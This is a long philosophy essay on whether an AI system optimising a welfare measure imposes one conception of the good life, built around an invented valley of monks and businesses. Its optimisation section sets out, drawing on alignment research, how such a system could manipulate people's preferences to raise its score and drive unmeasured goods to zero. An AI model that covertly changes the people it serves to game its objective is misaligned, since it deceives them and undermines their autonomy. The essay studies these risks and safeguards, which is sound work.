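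Perfectionists disagree about whether people who live better should get more. Some give extra weight to the greatest achievements, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as inegalitarian but not elitist, since lesser achievements still count. The philosopher Thomas Nagel seems to accept something like it when he says that no egalitarianism can be right if it would let haute cuisine disappear because not everyone can have it. Other perfectionists treat a rise from 9 to 10 as equal in value to a rise from 99 to 100. Spinoza thought that people don't have to compete for the most important goods, such as understanding. An optimiser that maximises a simple total sends money wherever a euro adds most to the score, which may well be to people whose lives score badly but cost little to improve, so it doesn't reward good living as such.

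### The argument in four premises

The second premise of the following argument against a welfare-optimising AI relies on Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, although Rawls doesn't give the argument himself.

1. A usable measure must rank lives that pursue different aims.
2. Any such ranking rests on values that some reasonable people reject.
3. A strong optimiser changes which lives are available to people.
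4. To change which lives are available to people, on grounds that they can reasonably reject, is to impose a conception of the good on them.

It follows that a strong optimiser acting on a usable measure imposes a conception of the good.

Someone could try to escape the first premise with a measure that leaves hard cases unranked. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that teaching may suit him better than surgery without there being one profession that would be best for him. Several may be no worse than any other. If ways of life are like this, a function that always ranks one first gives them an order they don't have. Wall, a perfectionist, has proposed that where reason can't rank two ideals that people in a society hold, a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly.

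A system that followed Wall's rule might rank both the retreat house and the business park above an empty lot, and leave the residents to choose between the two. That seems sensible, but the council wanted a system that would make this kind of choice itself, so the first premise still holds for any measure that can guide such choices.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how much the system controls. Advice about one building grant hardly changes which lives people can lead, but controlling taxes, schools and land for thirty years would change that a great deal.

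The fourth premise is false as it stands. Suppose a woman opens a cinema in the valley because she believes film is the highest art, and within five years the Saturday dance has closed for lack of dancers. She has changed which ways of life are available, on grounds the remaining dancers can reasonably reject, but it would be absurd to say she has imposed film on them.

A council can tax people and refuse them permission to build. The cinema owner has no such power over the dancers, who can hire another hall and don't have to buy a ticket. The premise becomes much more plausible if it covers only changes made through power that the people affected can't easily avoid or contest. By this standard, the ban on the monastery is an imposition, and so are the cut in its grant and the school programme if they are backed by the council's authority. A private ranking is not an imposition. The ambulance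 road isn't one either, because the monks, who may also need an ambulance, can accept the council's reason for building it.

With this change, the argument needs a further premise, which is that the AI system actually has power of this kind.

### Whether a privately built AI is a basic institution

A company would probably build the system, and Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, not for companies. Outside that structure, he leaves people relatively free to pursue their own aims. A developer could therefore argue that it is more like the cinema owner than the council.

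Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, rejects this defence for some systems in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that the basic structure already consists of people and technology working together. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare agencies to decide who is eligible for support, and lenders to decide who gets a mortgage. These systems also change the people they assess. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who notes that an engineer can study a bridge without affecting it, but when a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, their loan becomes more expensive and they become more likely to default.

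Gabriel takes two tests from Rawls. A practice meets the first if society needs to regulate it to keep background conditions fair over time, so that the combined effect of many separate transactions doesn't leave some people at the mercy of others. It meets the second if it profoundly and pervasively affects people's life chances. He thinks that AI systems in courts, welfare and credit now meet both tests, so the people who deploy them owe citizens a justification that people with different moral beliefs can accept. A company's private goals can't provide one. A welfare measure used to set the valley's taxes would need this kind of justification, and its designers' belief that comfort matters more would not be enough.

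Gabriel is less certain about AI outside these institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems probably meet the test of profound effects, because they influence what people believe and want, but he finds it unclear whether they meet the test about background conditions. He says these systems must at least be compatible with just institutions, and that citizens may have a right to be consulted about any technology with a great enough impact. He contrasts this demand for public justification with "unjust technological imposition".

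Lechterman, in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, sets out the opposing view that technology as such cannot belong to the basic structure. Principles of justice apply to the background rules that govern firms, and to a technology only insofar as major institutions use or regulate it. On this view, AI companies have no duty to promote justice or seek democratic input, and by trying to do so they may take over responsibilities that belong to the public. A developer that carefully builds a fair-minded welfare measure into its product might then overstep more than one that never considered welfare. Ferretti, in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, also divides moral responsibilities between governments and the private sector, and argues that legitimate democratic processes should validate the principles of AI ethics.

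The two sides disagree less about the valley than this suggests. If the council uses the system to set taxes, both apply principles of justice to it, whoever wrote the code. They differ over private products that shape many people's lives without any official role, such as an assistant that advises half the valley on careers and quietly favours the comfortable ones. Nobody has to use it, which makes it more like the cinema, but leaving may be hard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) says that private AI firms are making decisions of "genuine constitutional consequence", and notes that users can't take months of conversations and corrections with them to a competitor. This is still a much weaker power than the power to tax. Whether such an assistant imposes anything seems to depend on how easily people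 can leave it, whether they can find out what it favours, and whether they have an alternative.

### Whether disagreement should stop anyone acting on the truth

Perfectionists can object even to the narrower version of the fourth premise. If the monk's life really is worse than the entrepreneur's, they may ask why the monk's sincere and reasonable mistake should stop a government from acting on the truth. Raz adds that many valuable ways of life need political support, and that strict neutrality would threaten their survival.

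Tasioulas questions Rawls's step from reasonable disagreement to political restraint, arguing that it takes ethical judgement to decide whether such disagreement exists and what respect it calls for. Someone who says that we should respect the monk's view by not acting against it is making an ethical claim, and other reasonable people may reject it. So anyone who appeals to disagreement still has to take a stand on what is true.

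This reply shows that a state cannot avoid ethics altogether, but Rawls doesn't need it to. He openly relies on a moral view of citizens as free and equal. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* explains that if the state gives one doctrine priority, the citizens who hold it gain a privileged political status over everyone else. Rawls can therefore take a position on how citizens should treat one another without judging whether prayer is better than business. His critics will answer that people disagree just as reasonably about justice as about the good life, and it is not obvious why only disagreement about the good life should limit what a government may do.

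Anyone who agrees with Tasioulas here still has little reason to let an optimiser decide the valley's future. He thinks how we reach a decision can matter as well as what we decide. In diagnosing cancer, accuracy may be all that matters, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But in criminal sentencing, he thinks we would lose something important by using a machine, even a less biased one, because it can't answer for its decision as a fellow citizen can. Deciding whether the valley will still have a monastery in fifty years seems more like sentencing than diagnosis.

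### The charge that primary goods favour individualists

The same argument may defeat Rawls's own standard. His institutions have power that people can't avoid and compare people's positions by their shares of primary goods. If some reasonable people can reject that comparison as biased against their way of life, Rawls too is imposing a conception of the good.

Two critics made roughly this charge in 1973. Nagel argued in a review of *A Theory of Justice* that primary goods are not equally useful for every conception of the good. Income and free choice of occupation greatly help someone with a private project like the entrepreneur's, but do much less for someone whose good lies in a shared life under a common rule and who most needs other people to share it. Nagel concluded that the original position, despite its appearance of neutrality, has a strong individualistic bias. Adina Schwartz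 made a related objection in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*. As Piper summarises it in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Rawls's parties prefer more primary goods to fewer, which leads to a society based on a preference for more wealth. Someone who discovered she was a socialist once the veil of ignorance lifted would find such a society unacceptable.

*The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls, 1988) tries to correct, among other misunderstandings, the idea that Rawls's view is arbitrarily biased towards individualism. He concedes that a just society will suit some ways of life better than others, but denies that this alone is unjust to the people whose ways of life decline. He also doesn't offer his list of primary goods as an account of what makes life worth living. His society would be unjustly biased if, for example, unjust conditions allowed only individualistic ways of life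 to last, or made them so dominant that religious and communal groups couldn't flourish.

Rawls asks less of people than some other liberals do. Followers of Kant or Mill might want schools to teach every child to prize independence. Rawls would require a sect that withdraws from modern life to teach its children their rights, prepare them to support themselves and encourage them to deal fairly with others. He admits that even this may turn some of them into individualists, and that society may have to accept the result with regret.

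Rawls uses his own theory to judge whether conditions are just. He says the only way to tell whether a society leaves enough room for different ways of life is to ask which political conception of justice is most reasonable. Nagel's communitarian doubts that conception, but Rawls offers no independent standard for assessing the objection. This is the weak point in his argument, though any rival account of fair conditions would have to rely on some standard too.

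Every society loses some ways of life, but the designers of the valley's system could not use this defence to justify the loss of the monks' way of life. Rawls's institutions secure people's rights and a fair share of resources, and if the monastery then closes, it is because too few people used their freedom to join it. The comfort-heavy system would have steered children away from the monastery for years, because each child it steered away raised the score.

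## How optimisation turns a measure into a preference for some lives

The valley's system is invented, but Ruan and colleagues propose an objective much like it. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and add these up with weights that sum to 1 to get a single score, $F$. They then suggest that AI systems should maximise

$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

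where $\Pi$ stands for what such systems usually pursue now, such as profit or engagement, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. As AI makes goods abundant, $\beta$ would rise towards 1 and flourishing would come to dominate. They would also judge a policy or product by its Return on Flourishing, which is the change in $F$ divided by the resources spent.

The monks would do well on parts of this score, such as spiritual well-being, which has its own weight and whose indicators include contemplative practice. But the indicators of financial well-being include savings and pension coverage, and those of relational well-being include birth rates, to which a monastery contributes nothing. Ruan and colleagues describe the indicators as examples that users should adapt to the people they are measuring.

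Ruan and colleagues want limits on maximising $F$. They say an AI project should normally go ahead only if its Return on Flourishing is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds up under other reasonable weights and methods, and no feasible alternative does better. They imagine a firm whose new AI tools raise output by 15 per cent and cut errors by 12 per cent, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the project. They want the people affected to help set the weights and thresholds, and write that their framework is not "a ready-made universal reward function".

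The formula for $R$ contains none of these conditions, so we can look first at what maximising such a score does without them.

### Two communities and one budget

A hypothetical measure has two dimensions, spiritual well-being with a weight of 0.3 and material well-being with a weight of 0.7. Community A has grown up around a monastery and community B around a business park. One unit of resources spent in A adds 2 points of spiritual well-being and 0.5 of material well-being. One unit spent in B adds 0.5 points of spiritual well-being and 2 of material well-being.

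$$\text{A: } 0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.95 \qquad \text{B: } 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 2 = 1.55$$

These are the two communities' Returns on Flourishing. A system that maximises the total gives every unit to B. If we swap the weights, it gives every unit to A. The communities are mirror images, so neither is better at using resources, and only the weights explain who gets the money.

The gap doesn't need to be large. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, which most people would call close to neutral, A scores 1.235 and B scores 1.265. Anyone reading those scores in a report would conclude that the communities were about equally deserving, but the maximiser still gives B everything.

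A defender could say that public money should go where it does the most good, just as a health service buys the treatment that saves more lives per euro. That is a good argument when people agree on what the money should achieve. If A produced more than B in both dimensions, it would score higher under any weights, and B would have little to complain about. But here the claim that money does more good in B only restates the weights.

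The example is also unrealistic in one way that matters. The tenth chapel usually does less for a community than the first. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. If A gets a share $x$ of the budget, the system now maximises

$$0.95 \ln x + 1.55 \ln(1 - x)$$

and the best choice is $x = 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.55)$, or 38 per cent for A. With the nearly equal weights, A gets 49 per cent. So diminishing returns remove the all-or-nothing result, and they make small differences in the weights matter only a little. A still gets 38 per cent instead of half because the designers care more about material things than its residents do. The answer depends on how quickly returns fall, too. If they follow a square root instead of a logarithm, A gets 27 per cent.

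### Changing the people instead of the budget

To protect the monks in A, the council might require by law that each resident of both communities receive one unit a year. The system could then no longer raise the score by moving money, but it could still raise it by changing how people live. A monk who takes up B's way of life gets 1.55 points from the same unit instead of 0.95, so each convert adds 0.6 points a year. Equal shares create this gain. When the linear maximiser could send every unit to B, each unit already produced 1.55 points, so converting the monks would have added nothing.

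Rawls saw a similar incentive in the zero-one rule, under which society does better by teaching people simple desires. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formally model how an AI system might act on such an incentive. In their model, a person's way of evaluating things can change, including through the system's actions. Bob, for example, dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one he sees after that scores +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations as he makes them will therefore convert him, because the total becomes positive with the third theory he sees.

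Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that optimises over a long enough period will bring the change about. In community A, if persuading one resident loses 3 points in time and effort, the gains from conversion make up for that loss after five years. A system that counts only the next four years will not try to convert the monks, but one that counts thirty will, for a net gain of 15 points per convert.

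Bob's score depends on his current preferences, but a measure that never changes can also go wrong, as it does in the monks' case. Carroll and colleagues describe another way this can happen, in an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that keeps judging his life by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is. Judging people by one fixed standard can therefore lead a system to change them so that they no longer share it, if doing so scores well.

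Optimising a fixed measure also works against later changes of mind. Once A's residents have converted, each one who returned to the old life would lower measured welfare by 0.6 a year. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a milder form of this, in which widely used assistants tuned to people's past values slow the changes a society would otherwise make.

Not all such influence is sinister. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect decades of research suggesting that people form many of their preferences through what they do and the tools they use, so an AI system in regular use will affect them whatever its designers intend. Schools deliberately teach children to care about fairness, and doctors try to make smokers want to stop. A monk might even be grateful to someone who talked him into business. The system in the example is troubling because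 it chooses its arguments without regard to whether they are true. It would argue for business to a doubting novice because he is easy to persuade, and to a contented abbot if persuading him took little enough effort.

### Balanced lives and single-minded ones

Some measures, such as the HDI and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, use a geometric mean instead of a weighted sum. The benchmark scores AI models' answers on seven dimensions. The table compares three invented lives, each with seven equally weighted scores out of 100.

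| Life | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 on all seven dimensions | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 80 on six dimensions, 20 on the seventh | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| 100 on two dimensions, 58 on the other five | 70.0 | 67.8 |

The person with six scores of 80 ranks above the all-rounder on the plain average but below them on the geometric mean. To match the all-rounder's geometric mean of 70 without improving the weak dimension, that person would need to score more than 86 on each of the other six.

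The reason is that the geometric mean responds to percentage changes. If a life has a geometric mean of $G$, one more point in dimension $i$ adds about

$$\frac{G}{7x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the present score in that dimension. For the second life in the table, a point adds about 0.47 where the score is 20 and about 0.12 where it is 80. A system maximising this score would therefore work on whatever the person does worst. If the second life is the monk's and the weak dimension is comfort, the system has four times as much to gain by making him comfortable as by helping him pray. Of all the lives with a given average, the geometric mean ranks the perfectly even one highest. A hermit who scores zero for relationships scores zero altogether.

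The geometric mean suits countries better than it suits people who have given up one good to pursue another. Some philosophers think a well-rounded life is better than an equally accomplished lopsided one, but many violinists, mountaineers and monks would disagree. A designer who chooses the geometric mean to protect people from neglect takes a side in this disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

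Even for countries, the rule has effects that its designers may not have wanted. Ravallion (2012) found in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new version of the index gave much less implicit weight to long life in poor countries, relative to rich ones. Anand (2018) sets out both formulas in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, and they show how this happens. Under the plain average, one more year of life expectancy adds about 0.0051 to any country's score, up to the limit of 85 years. Under the geometric mean, it adds only 0.0042 in Benin, because the rule gives less credit for improving a country's best dimension, which in Benin is health. A system that maximised the index would gain less by lengthening lives there than in a country with equal scores in all three dimensions. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the Human Development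 Reports have never discussed the rate at which the index trades years of life for income.

### What the measure leaves out

Both rules count the monks' spiritual life, but a measure may omit other things they care about, such as silence. In a passage quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

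Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each of which uses up limited resources, and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. For example, if the objective includes comfort but not silence, the robot can score higher by trading a little silence for more comfort, so it cannot have reached a final state while there is any silence left to give up.

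Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers value the four equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement will raise each to about 7.1, and if the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14.1. In the researchers' own run of the example, the designers gain at first and then start to lose, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

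They also prove when optimising must eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. Roughly, this happens if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each further increase in an attribute adds less to the person's welfare relative to the resources it uses.

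The person in the model cares about the missing attributes and leaves them out only because listing everything they value would be impractical. Designers who leave silence out of a welfare measure may not care about it. If they don't, the score can rise for decades without their noticing anything wrong, while the monks lose what they most wanted to keep. The model puts only some of what the monks value at risk. Private prayer uses almost nothing that a business park needs, so the system would gain little by ending it. It would gain more by building on the quiet valley floor, which is flat and near a road.

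A measure can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that should pass through an intermediate stage to reach a valuable goal. If the objective rewards the intermediate stage at even a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent can score highest by staying there for ever. The case is stylised, but a similar problem could arise with financial well-being. Ruan and colleagues build on an earlier account of flourishing that includes financial security as a means to the other goods, but they give financial well-being a weight in $F$ alongside those goods. A system might therefore keep making A's residents more financially secure without ever promoting the goods that security was meant to support.

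### How much power each effect needs

A council clerk with a spreadsheet could calculate 0.95 and 1.55 and send the whole budget to B. This requires only arithmetic, control of the money and a rule to fund the option with the larger number. The same is true of the higher scores the geometric mean gives for balance. Better prediction mostly helps the system find more ways to act on the ranking.

Converting people also requires regular contact with them and some skill at persuasion, but the system needn't be especially advanced. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple automated agents raised cooperation across a network of people just by encouraging particular pairs to cooperate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each user wants, but concedes that such systems could find the arguments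 and emotional appeals that work best on a given person and gradually change what that person wants. An assistant that advises half the valley would have the necessary contact without any legal power over anyone.

The most extreme results seem to need great capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they value. Simple or random behaviour is safe because a system needs competence to do serious damage. One of their assumptions is that learning how good one outcome is tells the system nothing about any other, which is hardly true of welfare. They relax it by letting the system generalise perfectly within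 clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the information needed would probably still be enormous. However, the theorem concerns disasters by the designers' own standards, and the monks can lose their funding long before such a disaster.

### Caps, floors and weaker optimisation

A cap, such as the HDI's ceiling on income, limits how much any one dimension can contribute. UNDP lists nine countries that were above that ceiling in 2023. In the constant-returns version of the example, if there are 100 units to spend and each community's material points stop counting at 100, B reaches the cap after 50 units. Each further unit would add only 0.15 in B, against 0.95 in A, so A gets the other 50. If the points stop counting at 40 instead, A gets 80 units, and with a cap of 200 it gets none. A cap can therefore help A, but whoever sets it decides how much of the budget A receives, much as whoever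 set the weights did before.

A floor protects A more directly. If the council guarantees A at least 20 units, the system gives it exactly 20. The monks are safe from ruin, which may be what matters most to them, but every unit above the guarantee still goes to B.

The conditions that Ruan and colleagues propose would also help here. Cutting A off entirely would probably count as an unacceptable loss to a group. The shift to B would fail their robustness test if the acceptable weights on spiritual well-being fall on both sides of 0.5, where the ranking reverses. But it would pass that test if the people choosing the range settled on 0.2 to 0.4.

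Conversion is harder to stop in this way. Suppose each community has 100 residents and each resident gets one unit. Converts score higher than before and the remaining monks score the same, so no individual loses by the measure. But average spiritual well-being falls from 1.25 towards 0.5 as more people convert. A floor of 1.0 would stop the system after 33 conversions, a third of the community. The council could add a rule that losing members counts as a loss to A, but then it might object when residents leave for good reasons of their own.

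A limit on influence itself seems better suited to the problem, and Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's aims. Shortening the system's planning horizon has a similar purpose, and it would have protected the monks in the example where persuasion took five years to produce a gain. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and erodes the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

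"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for a system that can change people's preferences, including a fixed standard, and finds that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would protect A's residents from conversion, but in many cases it would also stop the system from acting at all, just as it would stop a therapist from treating most patients.

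The remaining option is to optimise the measure less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a poor objective can improve on the starting point if the system follows it weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their method rewards a high score but penalises the system for departing from how it would have behaved without the objective. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the system pursues the score.

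Suppose the valley's system awards grants one at a time and, without optimisation, would toss a coin between A and B. With the original weights, A gets about 35 grants in every 100 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 5 when $\lambda = 5$. Weaker optimisation therefore reduces the preference for B but doesn't reverse it, and it also weakens the system's preferences in every other choice. If the same system also chose where to put the hospital, and the council set $\lambda$ to zero to be fair to the monks, the hospital's location would be chosen at random too.

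## Whether happiness or satisfied preferences are neutral measures

In every measure tried on the valley so far, somebody other than the monks decided how to weigh comfort against peace of mind. The council could try to avoid this by telling the system to make the residents happy, or to give them what they want. A monk who loves praying would then count as well off because he loves it, and the designers wouldn't need an opinion about prayer.

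In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues against the idea that a government should make everyone's welfare equal. He sees why the idea attracts people. Money matters only for what it does in someone's life, so a government that equalised bank balances and ignored how the lives went would seem to mistake the means for the end. The valley's system maximises total welfare rather than equalising it, but most of Dworkin's argument is about what "welfare" could mean, and that part applies to both.

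### Pleasure

Rawls objected that maximising pleasure turns one kind of feeling into a dominant end. Dworkin's objection assumes less. He uses "enjoyment" broadly, to cover what people get from a harrowing play as well as from food and sunshine, and he agrees that nearly everyone wants some of it. But people give it very different weight. Of two scholars who value creative work, one may give up far more company and reputation for it than the other. A government that gives them equal enjoyment makes them unequal in something that one of them cares about more.

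Suppose a woman has spent six years looking after her father, who has dementia. She is tired and often bored. Her father would be just as content in a care home, and she would be more cheerful within a month of moving him, but she thinks leaving him to strangers would be the worst thing she had ever done. A system that maximises pleasure would tend to persuade her to move him, even if its designers had nothing against duty.

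A hedonist can reply that the score only records how her life feels, and that her life does feel bad. Dworkin describes a poet who writes in misery and thinks his talent was bad for him, in the sense that he would have enjoyed life more without it. The poet also thinks that any other life would have been a failure. A low score would accurately record his mood, but a system that succeeded in raising it would ruin his life by his own standards.

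Conflicts like this are probably unusual. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers usually matched. Where they differed, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain the choice. A happiness measure would therefore suit many people on many decisions, and would least suit those who, like the monk, care about something more than their mood.

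### Life satisfaction

The council could instead ask people to judge their own lives. Since 2011, Britain's statistical office has asked "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" in a survey that reaches about 200,000 adults a year. The woman looking after her father can give a high score in a week when she has barely slept, because she decides what counts.

A life-satisfaction question also leaves the respondent to decide what the numbers mean. Dworkin imagines asking two people, Jack and Jill, to label their lives on a scale from total failure to very great success. Jack may see a vast gap between "great success" and "very great success" where Jill sees hardly any. Dworkin thinks enough conversation could clear this up, but researchers can't have that conversation with everyone in a national survey. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*,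 Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale, which correlated with demographics. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who round their answers to a few favourite numbers. Education predicts who does this, and income does too, to a lesser extent. As a result, researchers have consistently underestimated how much income adds to life satisfaction. A system trained on the raw answers would make the same mistake and spend too little on raising incomes.

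*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) replicates more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being, allowing for the chance that people space the points on a scale slightly unevenly. This hardly ever changed whether an estimated effect was positive or negative, but it often changed how large one effect was relative to another. So the valley's system could probably learn from surveys that quiet and income both make people more satisfied. It couldn't reliably learn how much income makes up for a lost hour of quiet, which it needs to know to award the grant.

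Better surveys may fix these problems, but not Dworkin's main objection, which he illustrates with Jack and Jill. The two are equally wealthy, healthy and successful at work, and they enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is valuable, while Jill, persuaded by Nietzsche, thinks a life like hers has very little value. Jack therefore reports a high score and Jill a low one. Since they differ in their philosophy and not in how they live, Dworkin sees no reason to move money from Jack to Jill.

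Asking Jack and Jill to compare their lives with the best or worst they can imagine doesn't settle who is better off. Jack might put his life far above the worst and far below the best, while Jill puts hers close to both. Jack is then better off than Jill if we measure from the worst life, but worse off if we measure from the best. Dworkin thinks we should instead compare how much each of them can reasonably regret. Nobody can reasonably regret not living as long as Methuselah, but someone whom society has denied a fair share of resources can reasonably regret a great deal. We need a theory of fair shares to tell these cases apart, and asking people how satisfied they are was appealing because it let us do without one.

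### People who have learned to want little

Amartya Sen worried about people who expect too little because they have never had much. His examples include the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife, who limit their desires to what they can get and learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. Sen also cited a 1944 health survey from near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

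A measure of satisfaction would count many of these people as doing well. Dworkin describes a similar case in which everybody accepts a caste system. A man from a lower caste has less than his neighbours and believes he should have less. If he got more, he would be less satisfied overall, and so would a man from a higher caste. Dworkin answers that everyone's mistaken belief that an unequal system is just doesn't make it just.

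It seems right to discount the satisfaction of a labourer who has learned to want little because he is poor, but a monk has also learned to want little. If both give their lives the same score, a system that accepts only the monk's answer needs some way to distinguish them. It could look at how each man's preferences arose. The monk turned down a career, and the labourer never had the chance of one. This test takes no view about prayer, but it puts a high value on choosing one's own life, and most people acquired their language, their loyalties and often their religion without comparing alternatives. A monk who grew up in an orphanage attached to the monastery might fail it. Alternatively, the system could judge that the labourer lacks things that matter, such as food and schooling, while the monk lacks only luxuries. That is probably true, but the judgement requires at least a partial list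 of what is good for people.

### Expensive tastes and urgent needs

Measures based on preferences become problematic when some preferences cost much more to satisfy than others. Suppose a beer drinker gets as much satisfaction from a 4-euro beer as a champagne lover gets from a 36-euro bottle, and each further drink satisfies them as much as the first. The council has 400 euros to divide between them. It must give the champagne lover 360 euros and the beer drinker 40 to make them equally satisfied, but it must give the beer drinker everything to maximise total satisfaction.

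Dworkin objects to the first of these rules with the example of champagne tastes, much as Rawls used expensive wines. The second rule is no more attractive, since it leaves the champagne lover with nothing. Giving each person 200 euros looks fairer than either result, but the council can do this only by ignoring how satisfied each person is.

According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015), several egalitarians have replied that a government needs to compensate people only for bad luck, so someone who deliberately acquired expensive tastes may have no claim. Dworkin later argued that this position collapses. It would also be hard to apply in the valley, because the system would have to decide whether the monk is responsible for needing silence, and he may say that he chose his vocation or that God chose it for him.

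Ignoring satisfaction completely doesn't work either. Arneson (1989) compares Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities except that Smith needs expensive crutches to walk. If they get equal shares, Smith spends most of his on crutches. Nearly everyone thinks that Smith should get more and the champagne lover shouldn't, even if Smith and the champagne lover are equally dissatisfied. So something other than dissatisfaction must explain why only Smith should get more.

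*Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) distinguishes how strongly someone wants a thing from how urgent their claim to it is. Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people subjective if it rests only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. He gives the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but that doesn't give him as strong a claim to other people's help with building it as he has to their help with getting food. Scanlon thinks that we ordinarily judge by an objective standard and that subjective ones give answers we can't accept. He is less sure what justifies using an objective standard, and finds the available reasons inconclusive and possibly circular.

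The monks might not feel that Scanlon's distinction imposes on them. They may be ready to live on bread for a year to pay for a bell, and still agree that the council should first heat the house of a family with a sick child. They can think that the bell matters more than heating in God's eyes, but that their neighbours owe them less help with it. Urgency in this sense is about what people owe one another, much as Rawls's primary goods are. But a council that uses it gives up a purely subjective measure, because somebody has to decide that heating is urgent and bells are not.

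### Correcting mistaken preferences

Designers also have good reasons not to take preferences as they find them. A man who refuses a medicine because he thinks it is poison would want it if he knew the facts. Some desire theorists count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, which works well in this case. But the monks pray because they believe that God hears them, and designers who want to correct the monks' preferences for error have to decide whether that belief is true. If the designers are atheists, they may conclude that a fully informed monk would want a job in the business park. If they leave religious beliefs alone, they have to explain why they correct beliefs about medicine but not beliefs about God.

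They could correct only errors that the person would admit after seeing the evidence. This is much more modest and would leave most of the monks' faith unchanged. The result would still depend on who presents the evidence and for how long, especially if the presenter is a very persuasive AI system.

Another correction excludes preferences that are not about a person's own life. Parfit imagines hoping that a sick stranger recovers, then forgetting all about him. Years later the stranger is cured. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Dworkin imagines Charles, who cares about little except that no species should die out. When a dam wipes out a small fish, only a vast sum of public money, which he would spend on lobbying, could make him as satisfied as his neighbours. Dworkin concludes that a government equalising welfare should ignore such preferences. That is sensible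 when Charles is asking for money. But the monk's strongest wish is that people should worship God, and a measure that leaves it out would treat food and shelter as his main concerns.

Some corrections to preferences don't depend on a conception of the good. Dworkin would refuse extra resources to a racist who is unhappy that black people have as much as white people, because the racist's attitude is incompatible with equality. He can give this reason without judging which lives are worth living. Designers could exclude such preferences and still claim to be neutral between prayer and business, but not if they also corrected the monk's theology.

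### What people say they want

Using preferences to set the weights requires measuring them. In December 2011, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed Americans online about 136 aspects of well-being drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics (*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, 2012). Their main analysis covers 4,608 people. Each person faced 30 hypothetical choices between two options that differed on two to six aspects, such as a choice between slightly better health and much more freedom. The computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, so the researchers could work out how much each aspect influenced the choices.

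In choices about people's own lives, the overall well-being of the respondent and their family came first, followed by the family's happiness, health, and being a good, moral person. Life satisfaction ranked 11th and "how happy you feel" ranked 39th. Power over other people and social status came at the bottom. The rankings were similar across the groups the researchers compared, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Nearly every group put family, health and security near the top, but some of the differences between groups would matter a great deal to the monk.

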